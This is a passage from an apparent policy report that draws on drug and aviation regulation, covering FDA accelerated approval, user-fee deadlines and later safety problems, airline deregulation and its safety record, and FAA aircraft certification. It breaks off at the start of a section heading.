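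A drug can improve a measured sign of disease without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, counted 133 new drugs with accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, about one in nine new drugs. The use of surrogate endpoints also spread well beyond accelerated approval. *Informed decision‐making* cites a review of cancer drugs that found 194 approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, of which only 89 were accelerated. The rest were ordinary approvals, which usually carry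 no duty to confirm the benefit later.

Even a company required to run a confirming trial has little reason to hurry while it is already selling the drug, because the trial might end those sales. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress responded to such cases in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

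### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The FDA's budget in the late 1980s was too small for its workload, and applications piled up. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay for reviews, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. It agreed to finish 90% of reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, those likely to be a significant improvement on existing treatment, and within 12 months (later 10) for the others. A missed deadline no longer puts the drug on the market by default, as it did under the 1938 law, and the FDA can meet a deadline by refusing approval. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA could lose the money that pays its reviewers if it kept missing its targets.

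The figures from Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues show how long approval took, in median months from first application:

| Period | Standard drugs | Priority drugs | All new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1992 | 33.5 | 21.6 | 26.6 |
| 1992–1997 | 22.9 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| 1997–2002 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 2002–2007 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 2007–2012 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 2012–2017 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
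| 2017–2022 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

The 1992 law probably caused much of the fall in approval times. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, found that approval times fell by about 2% a year before 1992 and by 9% to 10% a year under the first fee law. It is harder to say whether the deadlines or the fee money did more, because both arrived together. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005.

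*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, but the total time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years. Testing must therefore have grown longer by roughly the two years that review saved. The fee law set deadlines for the FDA's review of the evidence, but producing that evidence takes most of the time.

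### The United States overtakes Europe

The drug lag that Wardell measured has since reversed. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, 2% to 3% of new drugs reached the American market first in the 1980s, compared with 60% in 1998. Downing and colleagues (2012) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA took a median of 322 days to approve new drugs from 2001 to 2010, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) took 366. Of 190 drugs that both agencies approved, the FDA approved 64% first.

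Europe had become stricter in the meantime. After thalidomide, a 1965 directive required member states of the European Community to authorise medicines before sale, and later directives specified the trials a company had to submit. The EMA opened in 1995 and now reviews most new drugs for the whole European Union. American patients therefore gained their lead partly because European regulators began demanding the kind of evidence the FDA had required since 1962.

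Whether a drug is approved first in the United States or Europe also depends on where the company applies first, and high American prices give companies a reason to start in the United States. But filing order does not explain the fall in the FDA's own review times. An agency with enough reviewers can require proof of effectiveness and still decide quickly.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

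In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 14% of these drugs later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

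The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had omitted many more. After the corrections, the rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. These rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

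In a later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would win approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no similar rise and fall around the sixth month before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the cluster of approvals moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the cluster.

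Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety. These estimates adjust for the disease, the year of application, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA.

The deadline is the more likely explanation for these drugs' later problems, but difficult drugs may both take longer to judge and be more likely to cause trouble. Approval near the deadline could then be a sign of a risky drug rather than a rushed review. The statistical controls account for some of the differences between drugs. Carpenter and colleagues also compared these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and obtained similar results, though no such comparison can rule out every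 hidden difference.

Carpenter and colleagues' evidence from advisory committees suggests that the harm arises late in a review, when officials and the company settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks. If so, the danger comes from rushing at the end of a review, and approval in the fourth month is not in itself a cause for concern. An agency might reduce the danger by giving reviewers a short extension to resolve remaining safety questions. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm overall.

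### What the speed was worth

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, who had advised the FDA's commissioner in 2003 and 2004, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the fee laws produced gains of $14 billion to $31 billion. Consumers received $7 billion to $20 billion of that. The researchers used American drug sales to estimate what drugs were worth to patients and companies, then calculated how much more they would be worth if they arrived sooner. At an interest rate of 3%, for example, a drug whose lifetime benefits are worth $10 billion gains about $300 million in value if it arrives a year earlier.

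They also converted the dollar gains into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by valuing each year at $100,000, so the figure is not a count of patients saved by faster approval. The method may understate the value of speed because it treats the benefits of a late drug as postponed, although someone who dies during the wait loses them altogether.

To estimate the harm, they counted deaths reported to the FDA for every drug approved under the fee laws that later left the market. Their estimate was about 56,000 years of life lost, which they called an extreme upper bound because it attributes all the harm from those drugs to the fee laws and ignores any benefit to patients.

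It is not an upper bound, because most injuries from medicines never reach the FDA's reporting system. For example, voluntary reports attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared heart attacks among Californian patients taking Vioxx and similar painkillers. Their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 additional heart attacks nationally, or 38,720 to 61,600 deaths at the 44% fatality rate they used. Philipson and colleagues put the loss at 16.2 years of life per death. On that basis, Vioxx alone caused the loss of between 627,000 and 998,000 years of life, more than twice the largest estimate of the gains from faster approval.

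An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the true number is uncertain. No one has shown that the FDA would have rejected Vioxx after a longer review. If the drug would have reached the market anyway, the fee laws only made its harm begin sooner, and they probably did more good than harm overall. But if a slower review would have stopped it, the harm from that one approval could outweigh all the laws' benefits. Because the net effect depends so heavily on a single widely used drug, an average over many approvals is a poor guide to it.

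### Fees, jobs and the Alzheimer's drug

The companies' payments grew from $29 million in 1993 to $908 million in 2018, when they covered about 80% of drug reviewers' salaries, according to MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020). Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how to use the money. The law also requires separate meetings for patients, consumers and other outsiders. In the most recent round of these meetings studied in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026), 45 of 54 participants had ties to the drug industry.

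AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that having to account for its budget to the companies it reviews weakens the FDA and gives the industry leverage. That risk seems real, but an individual company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The industry influences the agency's priorities, above all speed. AIDS patients also wanted faster approval, so the fee law alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, which requires policy to move away from the public interest.

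Reviewers' later careers raise a similar worry. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced FDA staff who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases, and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency went on to work or consult for the industry. A reviewer who hopes for such a job might go easy on a future employer. But few employers outside the industry need someone who can read a cancer trial, and companies may value a reputation for rigour. The figures show that there was an opportunity for influence, but not that it changed anyone's decisions.

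The approval of aducanumab is more direct evidence. Biogen developed the drug to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. In 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted failure. Further data then showed slightly slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020 none of the FDA's eleven outside advisers agreed that the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA still gave it accelerated approval the following June, using the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate, and three advisers then resigned.

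A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that FDA officials had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the advisers. This kind of evidence could support an accusation of capture, but it concerns one drug, and patient groups had also campaigned for approval. The choice of surrogate also had some basis, since lecanemab, a later drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. But nobody could have known that in 2021, and aducanumab's own trials had conflicting results.

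The damage was limited because others refused to follow the FDA. The European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against approval, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

### An agency guarding its reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues instead that the FDA's power depends on maintaining its reputation among doctors, companies, scientists, patients and Congress for competence and for protecting the public. Companies accept the agency's costly demands partly because doctors trust its judgement, which makes its approval more valuable. Officials therefore have reasons to resist the industry even when nobody forces them to.

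Concern for reputation explains some of the FDA's decisions that capture does not. An agency that served the industry is unlikely to have doubled the cost of developing drugs in the 1960s. Concern for reputation can also explain the change in the 1980s, when dying patients damaged the FDA's standing by accusing it of cruelty. In earlier work, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had well-funded patient organisations and more press coverage. Patients with rare or unfashionable diseases may therefore wait longer, even if no company lobbied for that outcome.

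Reputation gives uneven protection, though. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an agency that misses a deadline faces a quick and certain penalty, while the harm to its reputation from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Tying funding to deadlines shifts the agency's attention from the risk of a bad approval to the risk of a missed deadline.

### What it costs to reach the market

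Critics of an *FDA for AI* in R Street's sequel say that mainly large companies can endure drug approval, and development costs seem to support this. The best-known estimate, from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), is an average of $2.6 billion per new drug. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) estimated an average of about $1.3 billion and a median of about $1 billion.

Both figures for the cost of a successful drug include a share of the cost of failures, since only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. They also include the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. At 10.5% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. Before this adjustment, DiMasi and colleagues' figure was $1.4 billion.

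The estimates differ largely because they describe different companies. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential data from ten firms, most of them large. Wouters and colleagues used public financial filings, which had usable figures for 63 of the 355 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, many from smaller firms. Large companies run bigger programmes and may choose diseases that need bigger trials. Public filings can also miss early research, or work that another company did on a drug before selling the rights to it. Outsiders cannot check the confidential data, and the 63 drugs may not be typical, so a range of $1 billion to $3 billion is more useful than either average.

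Regulation does not account for the full cost of clinical trials, since companies would run some trials anyway. That cost is the main barrier to entry. The FDA's application fee is far lower, at about $2.4 million in 2016, and small companies can obtain waivers.

### Early entrants, small firms and generics

Approval can favour established drugs even if every company has the same resources. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter et al., 2010) found that the first drugs for a disease tend to pass through review faster than later ones. When patients have no treatment, officials are under pressure to decide, and each additional drug makes the next less urgent. Early companies therefore gain an incumbent advantage without having to ask for it, because they have more time with fewer rivals.

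Small firms have nevertheless flourished in drug research. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) that they accounted for more than 70% of the drugs in final-stage trials. Companies with revenues of at least $1 billion had started developing only about 20% of those drugs, but they accounted for more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009. The two figures cover different sets of drugs, so the gap does not measure exactly how many drugs change hands. It fits the usual pattern, in which a small firm finds a promising compound, then licenses it or sells itself to a large firm that can pay for the last trials and the marketing.

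Licensing has therefore not closed the industry to newcomers, but many of them reach patients only through an incumbent. This arrangement requires that buyers be able to value a product before it is approved. Patents make this possible, and so do trial results, because a small firm can use good phase 2 data to attract a buyer.

The clearest gain for competition came from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which changed the approval rules. Before the Act, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a recent drug often had to run its own trials, even after the patent had expired. Having to prove again what was already known was much of the barrier to competition. The Act let the company rely on the original trials if it showed that its version contained the same active ingredient and delivered it to the body in the same way. In return, makers of original drugs received longer patents and periods of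 protection from copies. Darrow and colleagues report that the median number of generic drugs approved each year rose from 136 before the Act to 284 between 1985 and 2012, and 588 after that. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

### Vouchers and thinner evidence

By 2025 the FDA's leaders wanted to decide on drugs much faster still, and Makary, then commissioner, introduced a national priority voucher that promised a decision in one to two months. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, the company could submit its application in parts and talk to officials more often, and a council from across the agency then reviewed the application.

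The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) notes that experts had repeatedly questioned how the agency chose recipients. Older priority reviews depend mainly on the disease and the drug's likely benefit, whereas choosing drugs by "national priorities" leaves more room for political favour. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency also seems to have stopped publishing the letters explaining its rejections. The health department says the voucher pilot continues.

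The fee law had sped up reviews by funding more staff, and it is doubtful that an agency can decide in weeks while it loses experienced people. In March 2025 the department announced that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said that drug reviewers would keep theirs. The drug centre then lost two directors in the last two months of the year. In November 2026 the FDA still had no confirmed commissioner, and RAPS's *This Week* reported that a Senate committee had scheduled a vote on the president's nominee.

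The change in evidence standards may last longer than the vouchers. The February 2026 announcement that one main trial would normally be enough confirmed a long trend. Darrow and colleagues found that 81% of new drugs had at least two such trials in 1995–97, but only 53% did in 2015–17. The typical number of patients studied hardly changed, from 774 to 816. But a second trial also guards against mistakes in how researchers ran the first, which adding patients to a single trial cannot do.

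The current fee agreement runs until September 2027, and the FDA and the industry are already negotiating its successor.

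## US airlines: ending economic licences while keeping safety certificates

For forty years, the US government could keep an airline out of a market because existing airlines already provided enough service, a power the FDA does not have over drugs. It could also ground unsafe airlines. In 1978 Congress gave up control of market entry but kept control of safety, which makes it possible to see the effects of each kind of licence separately.

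### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Its five members decided which airlines could fly between which cities, approved fares, paid subsidies and ruled on mergers. As Ascik (1978) explains in *Airline Deregulation*, a Heritage Foundation paper, an airline that wanted a new route had to be "fit, willing and able" to run the service and obey the rules, and had to prove that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service.

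Suppose two airlines already fly between Chicago and Denver with many empty seats, and another company with a spotless record and sound finances applies to fly the route at a lower fare. It would pass the fitness test, but the Board could still refuse it because the route had enough flights or because it would take passengers from the existing airlines. Those airlines could make these arguments at the hearing. Senate reformers drafting a new law in 1977 had to state that diverting traffic from another airline was not in itself a reason for refusal.

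The industry had asked for this system. Michael Levine, a lawyer who had worked at the Board, wrote in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the airlines lobbied for a couple of years to get a regulator of their own, and that Congress used a draft by a lawyer for their trade association. That is much closer to Stigler's account of regulation than anything in the history of the 1962 drug law. There was also a respectable public argument for protection in 1938, when flying was a small business and most travellers took the train. That argument was much weaker by the 1970s, when the airlines carried more than 200 times as much traffic.

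### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The trunk airlines, which flew the long routes between large cities, carried nearly 90% of domestic passenger traffic in the early 1970s, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study by Congress's auditors. FindLaw (1998) counts 16 of them in 1938 and ten survivors in 1978. The *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation* (1977) counts 19 originally and 11 remaining, including Pan Am. On either count, the Board had admitted no new ones. Ascik's paper reports that 79 companies had applied since 1950, often offering lower fares.

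The Board did let in smaller airlines, provided they did not compete with the trunk airlines. It licensed local carriers after the Second World War and exempted aircraft with no more than 30 seats from its certificate requirement. Federal Express built its parcel business with small jets under such an exemption.

The Board could block an application without ruling on it, as it did with World Airways. World, a charter airline, applied in 1966 to carry passengers between the Los Angeles area and New York for $79. The Board gave the application low priority because other airlines already served the route, and it lapsed under another Board rule after three years without a hearing. World later tried again at $89, when the usual fare was $174. Levine, who was at the Board around the time of the first application, had calculated with an economist that World could fill two-thirds to three-quarters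 of its seats and earn 30% to 40% on its investment.

For almost six years in the early 1970s, the Board went further and refused to hear any application to change routes, according to *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?* by Alfred Kahn, an economist who later chaired the Board.

In another case the Board tried to use safety powers for an economic purpose. A Beverly Hills businessman named Pessis planned cheap flights to Luxembourg from Tijuana, Mexico, in modern DC-10s with experienced crews. As Levine tells it, the Board wanted the FAA, which regulated safety, to stop them. The FAA replied that it did not see how it could. The Board then let it be known that a sky marshal might force the first flight down at gunpoint. The passengers gave up, and Mexico eventually withdrew the airline's licence.

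### Fares inside California and Texas

The Board controlled flights between states. An airline that flew only within California or Texas answered instead to a state commission, which was usually less restrictive than the Board. The FAA still had to certify its aircraft, pilots and mechanics. These airlines show what happened when a carrier needed a federal safety licence but not a federal economic one.

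Levine, in a 1965 law review article, and the economist William Jordan, in a 1970 book, found that the California airlines charged roughly half as much as the airlines under the Board. The fares that Levine collected in early 1976 show the same gap. The distances here are approximate:

| Route | Miles | Fare under state rules | Fare under the Board | Cents per mile, state | Cents per mile, Board |
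|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 340 | $22.50 | $44 | 6.6 | 12.9 |
| Dallas–San Antonio, working hours | 250 | $25 | $37 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Dallas–San Antonio, nights and weekends | 250 | $15 | $37 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Boston–Washington | 400 | none | $51 | none | 12.8 |

The two Los Angeles fares could apply to the same flight. A passenger who bought the ticket outside California paid the Board's price.

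Fares were high partly because airlines that could not compete on price competed on comfort and frequency. The DC-10 could carry about 350 people, but American airlines usually fitted it with about 250 seats and filled half of them. If a flight costs $10,000 to operate, 125 passengers must pay $80 each to cover it, but 250 passengers would pay only $40 each. The high fares did not make the airlines rich, because they spent the money on flying empty seats. According to Kahn's figures, the trunk airlines earned an average of only 3% on their shareholders' capital in the first half of the 1970s.

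According to Ascik, defenders of the Board called the comparison unfair because the intrastate airlines flew busy routes, had no duty to serve small towns and could bring most crews home at night. The point about busy routes has some merit, but Boston–Washington was busy too. The point about small towns is weaker, since the Board had let airlines abandon about 180 places in 15 years.

GAO tried to correct for such differences. It reworked a study by the economist Theodore Keeler, who had started from the trunk airlines' own costs and estimated what they would have been with fuller aircraft, more seats and other efficiencies that some airlines had already achieved. On this basis, fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22% to 52% higher than necessary, and passengers overpaid by $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Fares could therefore have been 18% to 34% lower, compared with the 50% that the California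 fares suggest. In exchange, passengers would have had to accept more crowded aircraft and, on some routes, fewer flights.

### The 1958 and 1978 Acts

*The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, from Yesterday's Airlines, notes that the Board wrote safety rules as well as setting fares until 1958. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved safety rules to a new agency, now the FAA, and left routes and fares with the Board. This meant that a later Congress could close the Board without disturbing the FAA, although Congress did not intend the 1958 split as preparation for deregulation.

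The pressure to end economic licensing came largely from outside the industry. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board, with 72 witnesses testifying over ten days (Kennedy, 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*). The hearings made the intrastate fares much more widely known. Most of the regulated airlines and the unions opposed reform, according to a debate published by the Cato Institute (1977). Some opponents warned of unsafe new airlines, but GAO found that both the Department of Transportation and the airlines' own trade association had agreed that safety was no argument for or against economic regulation.

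In 1976 Levine expected the reformers to lose, because airlines, aircraft makers, the Board's staff and members of Congress all had interests to protect. Stigler's theory also implied that they would lose, but they won within three years. Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform. The Board concluded that economic regulation no longer served the public, and under Kahn, who became chairman in 1977, it started approving discounts and new routes. The Board had protected the airlines for decades before it helped to end that protection, so even strong evidence of capture does not show that capture is permanent.

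The Airline Deregulation Act, passed in October 1978, reversed the burden of proof for new services. A new service now only had to be consistent with the public convenience and necessity, and anyone who objected had to show that it was not. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. The Act's statement of policy called for preventing "any deterioration in established safety procedures", and airlines still needed safety certificates from the FAA.

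### New airlines, bankruptcies and mergers

New airlines appeared quickly. People Express began flying in 1981 with very low fares, and Southwest, which had started out flying only within Texas, expanded across the country. Average fares have fallen by roughly half since 1978 after inflation. The Act does not account for all of that drop, because better aircraft had already been lowering fares for decades. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in the 1990s that fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation, which is within the range implied by the GAO figures.

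Many of the newcomers and some of the old trunk airlines failed. By the early 1990s the industry had gone through more than 150 bankruptcies and 50 mergers. Pan Am and Eastern shut down in 1991. Lower fares came partly at the expense of employees, many of whom lost their jobs or took pay cuts.

Between 2008 and 2013, another round of mergers joined Delta with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran, and American with US Airways. The four resulting companies carry between two-thirds and four-fifths of domestic traffic, depending on whether one counts the regional airlines that fly for them. Dempsey (2008), a long-standing critic of deregulation, had already described the industry as very highly concentrated before most of those mergers.

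The reformers had not expected this. Levine predicted many more airlines, each smaller than the existing ones, because medium-sized carriers such as Continental had lower costs than the largest, such as American. According to a 1992 essay in The American Prospect, people generally believed that airlines did not need to be big to be efficient. The reformers underestimated the advantage of running a hub. An airline that connects 20 cities through one central airport can sell tickets for 210 pairs of cities, 20 to or from the hub and 190 with a change of aircraft. Adding one more city gives it 21 more pairs. A newcomer that starts flying to the same city from the hub gains only one pair, and must fill its aircraft from that market alone. Loyalty schemes added to the large airlines' advantage by rewarding passengers for staying with a large network.

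Concentration is a fair criticism of the reformers' predictions but a poor reason to bring back the Board. The Board itself approved mergers that reduced the number of trunk airlines. In the late 1970s United had 19.9% of the market, American 14.2% and Delta 12.3%, and none of today's leaders has a much larger share than United had then. National shares are also a poor measure of the choice passengers have on a particular journey. The Board often let only one or two airlines fly a route, whereas several airlines may now offer the same trip, each with a connection at a different hub.

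Government decisions also contributed to the concentration. In 1986 the Department of Transportation approved the mergers of Northwest with Republic and TWA with Ozark, although the Justice Department objected to both. A few crowded airports ration take-off and landing slots, and the older airlines hold many of them. Foreign airlines may not carry passengers between American cities, one of the economic restrictions that remained after deregulation in 1978. A chapter from the Mercatus Center criticises the remaining controls. Letting officials refuse a new airline because the market already had enough airlines would not make any of these problems easier to solve.

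Merger control also has limits, because blocking a merger does not ensure that the target airline survives. In January 2024, a court stopped JetBlue from buying Spirit, a low-fare rival, to preserve competition. Spirit filed for bankruptcy that November and again in August 2025.

### Accidents after deregulation

Critics feared that airlines under pressure to cut prices would spend less on maintenance and training, which passengers cannot see. In *Fear of Flying?*, the economist Nancy Rose (1991) reviewed the first decade of evidence. She projected the 1955 to 1977 trend in accident rates forward and found that the later rates closely followed it. Total accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

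A steady trend does not prove that deregulation was harmless, because accidents might otherwise have fallen faster. The causes of accidents are better evidence. If airlines had neglected maintenance, equipment failures should have caused more accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose research Rose describes, found that the rate of accidents starting with equipment failure fell by 71% between the 1970s and the early 1980s, more than the overall accident rate did. A separate study of 42 jet engines found that airlines left longer gaps between workshop visits after 1978, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

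The record of the new airlines is harder to read. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated the chance that a passenger would die on a flight:

| Airlines | Period | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|---|
| All US domestic jet airlines | 1971–78 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All US domestic jet airlines | 1979–86 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Established airlines only | 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| 19 new airlines only | 1979–86 | 1 in 870,000 |

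By this measure the newcomers were more than 13 times as dangerous. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one accident each, and they flew so little that three accidents produced a very high rate. Total accidents are more common and so give a steadier measure. On that measure, most studies found the newcomers no worse, and one found that their rate was less than half that of established airlines in similar circumstances. Some studies count World Airways, the company whose application had lapsed, as a newcomer, though it had flown charters for decades. It had two accidents between 1981 and 1985, which came to 51 per million departures because it made so few scheduled flights.

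There are still reasons to take the higher fatality rate seriously. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents the next year. A rise in the profit margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. Experienced airlines also had fewer fatal accidents. Deregulation produced many small, young and unprofitable airlines, so it probably added some risk, even though the total risk fell.

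In 1996 a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The low-fare airline was less than three years old. Investigators blamed a maintenance contractor for mishandling oxygen generators, ValuJet for supervising the contractor poorly, and the FAA for supervising ValuJet poorly. A test of market need might have kept ValuJet out of the industry, but it would have kept out careful newcomers too, whereas closer inspection deals with the danger directly.

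Small commuter airlines provide some evidence that safety rules work without economic limits on entry. They took over many routes that jet airlines dropped, and in the early 1980s their passengers were more than three times as likely to die as those on the old trunk airlines. In 1978, the year of deregulation, the FAA tightened its requirements for commuter pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. The death rate per passenger then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents of the kinds the new rules addressed. Rose notes that commuters belonging to one large airline's network had already matched the jets' safety record in the 1970s, which suggests that small aircraft and remote airports did not fully explain the other commuters' worse record.

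Cheaper flights also led people to fly instead of drive. One study estimated that this prevented 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought the figure implausible, because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any year of the 1980s.

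The market alone would be a weak substitute for the FAA. In a study of fatal crashes from 1962 to 1985, an airline's shares fell by an average of about 1.3% on the next trading day. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash may have lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, but most of the effect disappeared within two months. The strongest reaction followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago, when its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10, so Rose suspected that investors feared the regulator's reaction at least as much as that of passengers.

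When she wrote, accident rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, and she advised watching them. The rise did not last. American airlines had 46 fatal accidents in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in the ten years to about 2015, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety*, even as passenger numbers grew enormously. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale. Then in January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

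### What a new airline still has to prove

A new airline still needs two federal approvals. The Department of Transportation applies the old test of whether the airline is "fit, willing and able". The Department examines the managers' experience and their record of obeying the law, and normally expects the airline to have enough money to cover start-up costs and three months of operations without revenue. American citizens must control the company and hold at least 75% of the voting shares. The FAA then checks the airline's manuals, training and maintenance, and observes its test flights before it may sell seats.

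The financial requirement has a safety purpose, although it can look like a remnant of economic licensing because it doesn't directly concern engines or pilots. Rose found that small airlines that are short of money have more accidents. The requirement also differs from the necessity test in the way that matters most for competition, because officials check whether the company can pay its bills and don't consider how many airlines already fly the route.

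Rivals can still object to a new airline, but on different grounds. When Virgin America applied in 2005, established airlines said that the British businessman Richard Branson's group would really control it. The department provisionally agreed with them, and Virgin America had to change its ownership and management before it began flying in August 2007. The objections delayed the new competitor by more than a year, but could not keep it out once it met the conditions.

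A test of market need, like a cap on taxis, can exclude a good applicant just for applying late. A safety test excludes good applicants only through its cost and delay, but both can grow. After the Buffalo crash, Congress required most new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience instead of 250, although both pilots in that crash had more than 1,500. Regional airlines have complained ever since that the rule makes pilots scarce.

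The certificate is also worth money. In 2018 Andrew Levy, a former United executive who wanted to start a low-fare airline, bought a small charter company that already held one. He renamed it Avelo, and it began selling scheduled flights in 2021.

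## Aircraft certification, delegation to manufacturers and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airline that holds both federal approvals still needs aircraft whose design the FAA has approved. The Airline Deregulation Act did not change that requirement. Federal certification began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the first of three statutes through which the National Academies trace the FAA's powers. It therefore predates the Civil Aeronautics Board and has continued for four decades since the Board closed.

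### From drawings to passenger flights

The maker of a new aircraft first agrees with the FAA on a certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Most of these rules already exist and are specific. One requires that everyone on a full airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits. If a design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. The FAA can also exempt a design from a rule, or accept a feature that doesn't meet the rule but is equally safe.

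The maker then drafts plans that state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates these plans before the main tests begin, according to its *How it Works* (2026). An aircraft maker therefore knows in far more detail than a drug company what it will have to prove.

Several separate approvals follow:

- A **type certificate** approves the design. As GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* points out, it does not authorise anyone to fly the aircraft.
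- A **production certificate** lets the maker build copies of the approved design, after the FAA has audited its factory and quality controls.
- An **airworthiness certificate** covers one aircraft. It certifies that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.
- **Operator approval** lets a particular airline fly the type, as part of the FAA's checks on the airline itself.

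The FAA can also impose new requirements after certifying an aircraft. If a fault appears in service, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft affected. In January 2013, after batteries burned on two 787s, it grounded the American 787 fleet, and regulators elsewhere did the same. The aircraft stayed grounded for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a metal box.

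### One failure in a billion hours

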